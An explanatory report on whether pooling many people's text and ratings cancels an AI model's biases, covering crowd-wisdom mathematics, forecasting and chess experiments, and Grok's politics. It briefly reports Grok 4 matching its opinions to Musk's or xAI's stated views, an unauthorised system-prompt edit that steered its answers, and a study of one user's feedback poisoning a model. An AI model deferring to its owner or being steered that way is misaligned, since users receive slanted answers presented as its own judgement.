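# Would an AI trained on many people's contributions average out their biases? Evidence from crowds, Wikipedia and human feedback

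## What does it mean for an AI to average out its contributors' biases?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, learns to write from web pages, books and forum posts by millions of people. Later, a smaller group of paid workers and ordinary users judges its answers. Wikipedia similarly combines volunteers' additions and deletions into articles, without needing AI. In this report, a contributor is anyone whose text, edit, rating or vote goes into such a pool, and an aggregation rule is the method that turns the many contributions into one result. Means, medians, majority votes and statistical models fitted to ratings are all aggregation rules.

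Some people hope that pooling many people's judgments produces a result fairer than any one contributor's. Suppose a thousand people rate an answer from 0 to 10 and the developer takes the mean. If one rater with a grudge gives 0 instead of 5, the mean falls by 0.005 points. If another rater is too generous by five points, the two errors cancel. Other individual biases cancel in the same way, provided that contributors judge independently and their biases have no common direction. With enough such contributors, no one person's biases determine the result, whether that person is a user or works at the company. Nearly all the problems with this argument concern whether those two conditions hold.

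The same reasoning applies to language models because a model learns to imitate a group rather than one person, as Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. A group that votes with equal weights can average out the bias of each member. Abreu and colleagues add that this works only if the members' errors are independent, and that non-experts often share misconceptions.

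Developers rely on this argument when they let users' ratings shape a product. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports a common assumption that pooling many users' preferences dilutes any one user's biased or malicious input, which is one reason companies have regarded such feedback as low-risk. The paper disputes this assumption with an experiment in which a single user changes what a model asserts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a reason that has more to do with legitimacy than with statistics. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. A more ambitious form of the idea, so far only a sketch, would use feedback from all users to continually make small adjustments to part of the model itself. Communities with different norms could have their own versions, and some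 feedback from everybody would keep those versions within bounds.

### Three kinds of bias

Whether contributors' biases cancel out depends more on how they relate to one another than on how large they are. Suppose one diner who reviews a restaurant online hates coriander and marks down every dish that contains it. This is an idiosyncratic bias, an error or slant that is particular to one contributor and unrelated to those of others. A few hundred more reviews will make its effect on the restaurant's average rating negligible.

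The restaurant also overlooks a harbour, and nearly everyone who eats there rates the food half a star too high because of the view. This is a shared bias, meaning that most contributors have it, and in the same direction. More reviews make the average more stable but don't correct it, because nearly all of them are also half a star too high.

Suppose a business's competitor persuades 30 friends to give it one-star reviews. This is a coordinated bias, meaning one that a group deliberately adds to the pool together. How much harm it does depends on the size of the pool and the aggregation rule. If everyone else gives four stars, 30 hostile reviews out of 3,000 lower the mean to 3.97, while 30 out of 60 lower it to 2.5.

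The same slant can be a quirk in one pool of contributors and a shared bias in another. For example, a preference for American spelling is unusual among contributors from Leeds but common among contributors from Ohio. Predicting whether a slant will cancel therefore requires knowing about the whole pool, not just the person who has it.

### Where the contributions go in

People's contributions enter a language model at two points, and the pooling works differently at each.

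Developers begin training a model by collecting a large amount of text and splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token the author actually wrote a little more probable, without checking whether the author was right. If seven writers in ten complete a sentence about Australia's capital with "Canberra" and three with "Sydney", a model that has learnt its text well will give the two cities probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3.

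So the weights store something closer to the spread of opinion than to its average. What users see depends on how the developer has the program choose answers. If it draws them in proportion to their probabilities, about three answers in ten will be "Sydney". Engineers can instead use low-temperature sampling, which makes the program give the most probable answer nearly every time. The same weights then behave much like a majority vote.

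Developers then use ratings in preference tuning, which trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters choose the best of two or more answers to the same prompt, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Other methods train the chatbot directly on the choices or button presses, without a reward model. According to Hillel and colleagues, providers collect feedback from ordinary users as well as paid annotators, and periodically update their models with it.

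A wiki combines its contributors' work through successive edits, without averaging them. Any reader can change most Wikipedia pages and add a short note explaining the change. The new version normally replaces the old one at once, but the software keeps every earlier version in a public page history. Other editors, many of whom follow lists of recent changes or of pages they care about, can leave the edit alone, rewrite it, or revert it (restore an earlier version). When they disagree, they argue on a discussion page attached to the article. The article at any moment is the latest version that nobody has undone, and an editor with time and persistence has more influence on it than one who passes through once.

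### One developer's influence

Pooling is attractive partly because the alternative is to let one company or one owner decide what a chatbot tells millions of people. Some of the clearest evidence that this can happen comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which he founded. The evidence concerns Grok's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Contributors have no part in writing it.

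In May 2025 Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa on X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification made on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the change bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI promised to publish its prompts and tighten its checks. At least on that topic and for a short time, one person's edit outweighed what the model had learnt from its millions of contributors.

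In July, xAI officially instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased, Fortune (2025) reported. The New York Times tested the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under xAI's successive system prompts. One question was which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So a few lines of instruction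 can shift a model's politics, but not with much precision.

A maker's views can also get into an AI's answers without anyone writing them down. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI admitted that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and match its answer to that.

Evidence from more than one company is harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. The ratings varied with the language of the question, as one would expect if each language has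 its own pool of writers. But they also varied with the region where the developer is based, and between companies in the same country. Google's Gemini described figures associated with progressive values more favourably, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. The researchers conclude that design choices matter as well as the text available in each language, though they did not try to identify the causes. Owners' politics alone would not easily explain why the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than they resembled Gemini.

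A test by the Washington Post in June 2026 complicates that story further. A reporter scored short answers to political questions by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the figures:

| Developer | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
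| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its model as built on conservative principles, yet the model leaned left far more often than right. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok's tilt likely comes from training on the same data as its rivals or on their output. If so, the pool of training material has a shared bias that developers cannot easily remove. Google's result suggests that a developer can at least train a model to present both sides.

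*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing a crowd with a single author. It compares Wikipedia's biographies of American politicians with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A text classifier estimated whether the author of each sentence supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was further to the right for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with a voting record in Congress, a biography's apparent slant rose about twice as steeply with the politician's own ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, so the most liberal politicians were moved left and the most conservative right. Grokipedia gave no measurable extra help to Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. The classifier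 cannot separate taking a side from describing one, which leaves some doubt about how much of this is bias. But the pattern looks more like a model writing about each politician in the voice of their supporters than like an owner promoting his friends.

### What the developer still decides

A developer still influences the result when it asks the public. For example, OpenAI's 2025 exercise, which the company described in some detail, was meant to compare public opinion with its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this document sets out how the company's models are supposed to behave and guides their training.

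OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and required all of them to read English. That requirement alone could give the group a shared bias that is common among English readers.

OpenAI also chose the questions. Participants ranked four ready-made answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and never reviewed the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had built the prompts around principles that people could plausibly regard as subjective, such as fairness and the presentation of opposing opinions. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but they had no way to express a view on a matter that no prompt covered.

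Combining the answers took more judgement. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and looked for places where people disagreed with its rankings. On average, people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. In one procedure, an AI model then proposed amendments to narrow the gap, and in another, a researcher read the responses and drafted the amendments. The company concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, so this stage left out most of the disagreement within it.

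Finally, a handful of OpenAI employees decided what the thousand participants' rankings would change. They weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. Nobody checked with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits, and some of its reasons for caution are good. For example, a person judging a single political answer has no reason to think about what happens when a system produces millions of them.

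Developers make the same choices, usually with less publicity, when they select websites for training text or hire raters.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

So far "bias" has meant both wrong answers and political leanings, but the averaging argument applies very differently to each. The question of what year a bridge opened has a true answer. Each contributor's error is the difference between her guess and that year, so we can ask whether the errors cancel even if no contributor knows the date.

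Whether a state should execute murderers is a different kind of question, because people who agree on every fact about deterrence and wrongful convictions can still answer it differently. It is far from obvious that either side is mistaken. In remarks that appear in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026), Stanford University researcher Andrew Hall says that answering most political questions requires adding one's values to the facts. Some philosophers hold that moral questions also have true answers, but they have no agreed set of answers against which to check a pool of ratings. The mean of many opinions on the death penalty measures what the contributors think, and adding contributors does not make it a better estimate of anything else.

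Calling an answer to such a question biased therefore requires a standard other than truth, and people use several. The Decoder uses majority opinion when it notes that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty although most Americans have long supported it. The Washington Post's scoring treats an answer with arguments from both sides as balanced. OpenAI's 80% figure measures agreement with the company's own principles. A chatbot that always repeated the majority view would pass by the first standard but look very one-sided by the second. Buyl and colleagues don't choose a standard, because they consider neutrality itself to be culturally and ideologically defined, and only map how models differ.

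Many real questions mix the two. Which side of American politics has been more violent since 2016 is partly a matter of record, because researchers can count incidents and deaths. But they first have to decide whether to count incidents or deaths, and which acts are political. If they work independently, their counting mistakes may well cancel out, but even researchers who make no mistakes can disagree about what belongs in the total.

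## When do individual errors cancel, and when do they remain?

When a question has a true answer, we can calculate how much of the contributors' error an average removes. Suppose people guess the weight of a parcel in grams. Each guess is the sum of the true weight, a shared bias b, and an individual error that averages zero across the population. The standard deviation of the individual errors, σ, measures how widely the guesses scatter. If the guesses follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one σ of their mean.

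Taking the mean of n guesses leaves b as it was, because every guess contains all of it. The individual errors partly cancel. If they are independent, their sum has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. So the expected squared error of the mean is:

b² + σ²/n

Adding contributors shrinks σ²/n towards zero but leaves b² unchanged. Suppose the guesses are on average 5 grams too high (b = 5) and have a spread σ of 20 grams. The typical error in the last column is the square root of the expected squared error.

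| Contributors | b² | σ²/n | Typical error (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.04 | 5.0 |

Averaging the first hundred people's estimates removes most of the error, and adding the next 9,900 removes less than half a gram more. An expert with no bias and a spread of 4 grams has a typical error of 4 grams, so she is more accurate than this crowd however large it gets. But if the crowd's shared bias, b, were 3 grams, 58 people would be enough to beat her.

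Anyone who collects the guesses can measure their spread, but can't estimate the shared error b from the guesses alone. Guesses that average 5 grams too high look the same as guesses that are right on average for a parcel 5 grams heavier.

### Correlated errors

Errors that contributors share can differ in direction from one question to the next. A newspaper that many forecasters read may make all of them too optimistic about an election and too pessimistic about a harvest. Such errors may average out over many questions, so that b is zero, but averaging the forecasters' answers to any one question doesn't remove them.

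The correlation r between two contributors' errors measures this. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always match. The variance of the sum now includes an extra rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of contributors, so the variance of the mean becomes σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A smaller number of independent people would give the same variance, and that number is the effective number of contributors:

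n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.1, a thousand people count as only about ten independent people, and so do a million, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. In the parcel example, this correlation raises the typical error of a thousand people from 5.0 grams to 8.1. Yet a correlation of 0.1 is easy to miss, since one person's error accounts for only 1% of the variance in another's.

The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised, also shows why variety matters. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) state in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* that the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 105 and 120. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. Their mean guess is 105, and the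 variance around it is 150. The squared error of the mean is 25, which equals 175 minus 150.

The theorem is an identity, so it holds for any set of guesses, however biased or correlated. The squared error of the mean is therefore never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. But making a group more varied doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. If the third person guesses 180 instead of 120, the variance rises from 150 to 1,550, but the average squared error of the individual guesses rises even more, so the mean is 25 too high instead of 5.

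### Majority votes

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the corresponding result for votes in 1785. Suppose 101 voters choose independently between two answers. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. With more voters, these figures approach 100% and zero. Voting therefore amplifies even a small tendency toward one answer, so a modest shared bias can make the wrong answer nearly certain.

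Voters can be right more often than not across many questions and still have this problem. Suppose the same voters are each right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, where a common misconception misleads them. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of 101 gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, for a score of about 51%.

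### Means, medians and organised groups

A coordinated bias can be much larger than ordinary people's errors, because a group can agree to report any figure it likes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contributors agree to report a figure 200 too high, while the other 950 guess with no shared bias and a spread of 20. These 50 raise the mean by 5% of 200, or 10.

The median, the middle value when all the guesses are in order, moves to only about 1.3 above the honest centre. The 50 false reports are all at the top, so the 500 lowest guesses all come from the 950 honest contributors. This means 52.6% of honest guesses fall below the median, instead of 50%. If the group reported a figure 2,000 too high, the mean would move by 100, but the median would still move by only about 1.3.

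A group that makes up more than half of the pool can still put the median wherever it wants. A small group can also shift the median without exaggerating. If the 50 people report a figure only 25 too high, they move both the mean and the median by about 1.3, so using the median doesn't help the developer. The median doesn't remove a shared bias either, because if nearly everyone's guess is too high, the middle guess is too.

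### Guessing the weight of an ox

The best-known demonstration that crowds can be accurate comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907) analysed the guesses in *Vox Populi*, discarding 13 defective or illegible cards and ranking the other 787. The entrants ranged from butchers and farmers who were expert at judging cattle to people with little to guide their guesses.

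Galton reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found small errors in both figures. The median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, so the median was 11 pounds, or about 0.9%, too high. The mean guess was exactly equal to the ox's weight.

The 787 guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, so the formula predicts that random error alone would put the mean about 2 pounds out. An exact match was therefore somewhat lucky, but any shared bias must have been very small. The conditions were also unusually favourable, with little to produce coordinated bias or correlated errors. Galton noted that the fee discouraged practical jokes, the prizes encouraged people to do their best, and oratory had not influenced anyone.

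This is also one of the most striking successes, and people tend to remember those. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites analyses of professional forecasts which suggest that the mean or median often beats a randomly chosen forecaster by only a modest margin.

Students in Zurich did much worse when Lorenz and colleagues asked them about Swiss geography and crime. The table gives results from 144 people's first guesses, which they made before learning anything about one another's guesses. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the guesses, which reduces the influence of very large ones.

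| Quantity | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Growth in Zurich's population, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

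A few enormous guesses made all six means too high, and the mean was closer to the truth than a student's own first guess only 21.3% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the average did better than the student's guess 77.1% of the time. But every median and geometric mean was too low, and three of the medians were less than half the true value. Using the median or geometric mean kept the extreme guesses from making the result too high, but it didn't correct the students' shared tendency to guess low.

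The mean was by far the worst rule for these questions, although it was the best for Galton's ox. Choosing a rule requires some idea of how people's guesses are likely to be wrong.

### When contributors see one another's answers

In the Zurich experiment, students in 12 groups of 12 sat in separate cubicles and answered each of six questions five times. For two questions they learnt nothing about the others' guesses, for two they saw the group's mean after each round, and for two they saw everyone's guesses. They earned money for each good guess, so they had a reason to use this information to get closer to the truth and no financial reason to conform.

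Seeing others' guesses made the students' answers much more alike without significantly reducing the error of the group's average. The right answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of guesses, so an outsider would on average have had to include about one more guess on each side of the middle to bracket it. Yet the students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds, because agreement looks like evidence of accuracy even when people have merely copied one another.

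*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) disputed this with a larger experiment, detailed in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018). The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. Some worked alone, while others joined networks of 40, saw the average guess of the people they were connected to, and revised their own guess twice.

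In 13 networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of guesses fell by 43%, as expected from the Zurich results. But the average individual error also fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12%, and the error of its mean by 10%. People who revised their guesses alone improved by only 3%, and the group's mean and median did not change significantly.

Becker attributes the improvement to differences in how much people revised their guesses. People whose first guesses were accurate tended to revise them less than others did, even after he allowed for how far their guesses were from their neighbours', so the group moved towards the more accurate guesses. Influence made the errors less independent, but it also reduced a bias the group would otherwise have shared.

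In another 13 networks, a randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group tended to follow that person. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Averaged over all 13 networks, influence did not reliably reduce or increase the error.

Becker thinks the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement that his own found. The questions may also matter. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and concluded that the shape of the network cannot explain the conflicting results unless the distribution of first guesses is also taken into account. The Zurich table shows how first guesses could affect the result. Most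 students guessed too low, but the mean some of them saw was far too high, so moving towards it often brought them closer to the truth by accident.

Together, the experiments suggest that complete independence is less essential than the simple formula implies. The important condition is that people who influence others are more accurate than those they influence. Becker's equal networks met this condition on questions about sweets and calories, where people seem to have had some sense of how good their guesses were. A widespread misconception is a harder case, because people who hold it may be just as confident as people who don't.

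### Crowds that stay wrong

Practice and having money at stake don't necessarily remove a shared bias. Sports betting is a good test because people often bet against a point spread. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays off only if the favourite wins by more than seven. Bettors therefore need to judge whether the spread is too large, not just which team is better.

*Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) describes a season-long experiment in which fans wagered over $20,000 on American football games. The researchers used spreads that disadvantaged the favourites, so picking the underdog was the better bet. The crowd still picked favourites more often, even when people knew the spreads were skewed, and this bias grew over the season. The researchers suggest that people explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced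 their reliance on intuition.

When Simmons and colleagues asked people to estimate the difference in points instead, the crowd's predictions were more accurate and no longer favoured either side, so the shared bias came largely from the form of the question. Choosing a side seems to lead people to ask which team is better, whereas estimating a margin makes them think about how much better. No method of combining the original bets could have recovered those estimates, because people had never made them.

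Sometimes a few people in a crowd know the right answer even though most are wrong. Giving more weight to confident people may not help find that answer. Becker notes that on yes-or-no questions, confidence seems to go with accuracy only when the majority is already right.

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a different method in 2017. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

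Suppose 65% say yes and expect 85% of people to agree with them. The 35% who say no know about Harrisburg but also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, people predict that about 20% will say no. In fact 35% do, so "no" is more popular than expected, and the method selects it although it lost the vote.

The method depends on the minority knowing the answer about Pennsylvania and also expecting the majority to get it wrong. If the people who say no are guessing, or don't realise that others will be wrong, their predictions may not reveal anything. The method also needs a prediction from every contributor, which an ordinary rating or thumbs-up doesn't provide. And it can't recover an answer that nobody in the crowd knows.

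### When contributors consult the same chatbot

Contributors who never meet can still make correlated errors if they take advice from the same source. Suppose a thousand raters each average their own estimate with the same chatbot answer, which is 10 too high. Even if the errors in their own estimates cancel perfectly, the mean of their final answers will be 5 too high.

Using the median doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 10% of raters copy the chatbot's answer exactly, which is off by 10, while everyone else guesses without shared bias and with a spread of 20. The mean moves by 1 and the median by about 2.8. The median ignores how far out an answer is, so it limits the effect of wild exaggerations but not of plausible errors.

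Using several chatbots helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Even at those levels, an unlimited crowd would count as only about three to ten independent forecasters.

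Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had passed to the people who could consult them. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, he compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved towards the actual outcomes, as people's forecasts do when they learn more. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

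This is weak evidence that chatbots leave crowds independent. Spiro calculates that the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters with good reason to trust themselves. On the 568 questions, they were more accurate than the best model, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.084 against 0.161. People who know less about a subject may defer to chatbots more readily. Spiro adds that Metaculus combines forecasts using a median that gives recent ones more weight, which could hide copying by a minority.

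The timing is also a problem. The second forecast came as little as two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people could have been consulting it regularly. And the models whose influence Spiro measured made their forecasts in 2025, so people could not have consulted them at the time. An experiment that gave only some forecasters access to a chatbot would be a much better test.

To test whether the models' biases were new, Spiro also compared how far the models and the human crowd overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome in each of five subject areas. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the models' and the crowd's overestimates had a correlation of 0.87. For technology, both overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models learnt biases that people already had. If so, a chatbot may only repeat a forecaster's mistake when she uses it to check her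 view. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what he would expect if forecasters were copying the models. Neither correlation is reliable, because there were only five subject areas and one of them had only six later questions.

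## Does a model trained on many people's output outperform them?

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out the conditions under which a language model can outperform everyone whose writing it learned from, even though it learns by predicting what they write. The paper calls this transcendence, meaning that the model's average score on a task is higher than that of every individual contributor.

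In their mathematical set-up, k experts answer questions. For each question, one expert picked at random supplies the answer that goes into the training data. The model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern in it. Its predictions are then best when its probability for each answer equals the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k

Here f₁(y | x) is the probability that the first expert gives answer y to question x. Drawing an answer from this mixture is the same as picking an expert at random and asking her. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model can't be right more often than the best expert, however much data it has.

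Imitation alone therefore doesn't cancel anyone's bias. If one contributor in a thousand always recommends his brother's restaurant, pooling makes that recommendation rare, but about one answer in a thousand will still include it.

### How a low temperature turns the mixture into a vote

The result changes when the developer lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours probable answers. Most chatbot software raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero, the most probable answer gets nearly all the probability. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula that has the same effect near zero.

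Suppose 60% of contributors answer one question correctly and the rest split evenly among four wrong answers. On a second question, 40% are right and the other 60% share a misconception. The table gives the model's chance of answering each question correctly.

| Temperature | Errors split over four answers | 60% share one misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
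| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Like Condorcet's majority votes, low-temperature sampling amplifies the most common answer. The right answer can be the most common without having a majority. If 10% of contributors give it and the other 90% spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform all its experts at low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable answer.

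The same arithmetic applies to questions of value, where people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. At a low temperature, an opinion that 40% of contributors hold almost disappears from the answers if the other 60% agree with one another.

A vote can also combine the knowledge of people who know different things. Suppose each of ten experts has mastered one subject and guesses among five answers in the other nine, so that each is right 28% of the time. On any question, the expert who knows the subject contributes 10% of the answers, all of them correct. The other nine experts' guesses are spread evenly, adding 18% to each of the five options. The right answer gets 28% and each wrong one 18%, so at a low temperature the model is always right.

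This depends on the nine guessing evenly. Suppose they instead choose one tempting wrong answer 40% of the time and each of the other four answers 15% of the time. Averaged over all ten experts, including the one who has mastered the subject, the tempting answer gets 36% and the right one 23.5%, so the model is always wrong.

### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess games from the website Lichess, which rates players by skill. From a collection of about a billion games, they trained three models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learnt to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

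The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models that had learnt from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players it had learnt from.

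Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers took games that the weakest model played at the low temperature and compared its moves with those it would have drawn at a temperature of 1 in the same positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits their explanation that a weak player often plays reasonably well until one serious blunder, and that if different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in each position is usually not a blunder.

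The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data was not diverse enough. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that random slips don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. If players rated 1500 mostly overlook the same things, a vote among them won't correct those mistakes.

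As evidence, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Their measure was entropy, which is zero when everyone makes the same move and highest when players spread their choices evenly over all legal moves. Average entropy was highest in the set with a limit of 1000 and lowest in the set with a limit of 1500, as the explanation predicts.

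But this is fairly weak evidence. Stronger players may make more similar moves because they agree on good ones, and low entropy could reflect agreement on either good or bad moves. With only three models, it may also be that a network of this size, playing without a view of the board, can't get much beyond 1500.

A chess model also resembles a vote less closely than the theory assumes. After about move 15, almost every position is new, so no group of players has ever chosen a move in it. The model has to treat similar positions alike, so it combines the habits of players who faced comparable ones. Language models have to do the same when a user asks a question that nobody has asked in quite the same words.

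Zhang and colleagues also tested language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the answers there too. They caution that their results show a model avoiding errors and give no evidence that it can find solutions a human expert could not.

### When the experts are mostly wrong

Abreu and colleagues, who include three of the chess researchers, call this removal of scattered errors "skill denoising". They measured it with invented facts, which the model could not have already learned. They started from a large network of facts about people, places and occupations, replaced all the names with fictional ones, and created simulated experts, each with its own version of the network. Each fact in an expert's version had a fixed probability of being right. If it was wrong, the program had swapped in another name of the same kind, such as the wrong country.

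The experts then "wrote" millions of short paragraphs, and the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on all of them. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

This is possible because about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones. The program draws each error separately, with every wrong name of the right kind equally likely. Real mistakes are seldom spread so evenly. For example, people who get Australia's capital wrong mostly say Sydney. If 25 of the 80 had agreed on one wrong name, it would have been more common than the right one.

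Abreu and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that a model can still outperform its contributors through what they call skill selection. Lawyers write more about law than others do, and cryptographers write more about cryptography. If people write mostly about what they know, the training data gives more weight to the people who are right on each subject, without anyone having to identify them. The model can then beat every contributor even at a temperature of 1. The proof that this is impossible doesn't apply, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

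People need to keep to their own subjects more strictly than one might expect. In the simulation, α measures how strictly they do this. Someone who is right about a subject with probability s writes down a given fact about it with probability αs + (1 − α). Suppose 10 people are right about a subject 90% of the time, and 90 others are right 5% of the time and otherwise share one misconception.

At α = 1, the pool contains on average 8.3 correct statements of a given fact and 5.2 incorrect ones, so the right answer has the majority. At α = 0.8, the experts write about as much as before, but the other 90 write nearly five times as much. The pool then contains on average 9.4 correct statements and 21.4 incorrect ones, so the misconception has a clear majority.

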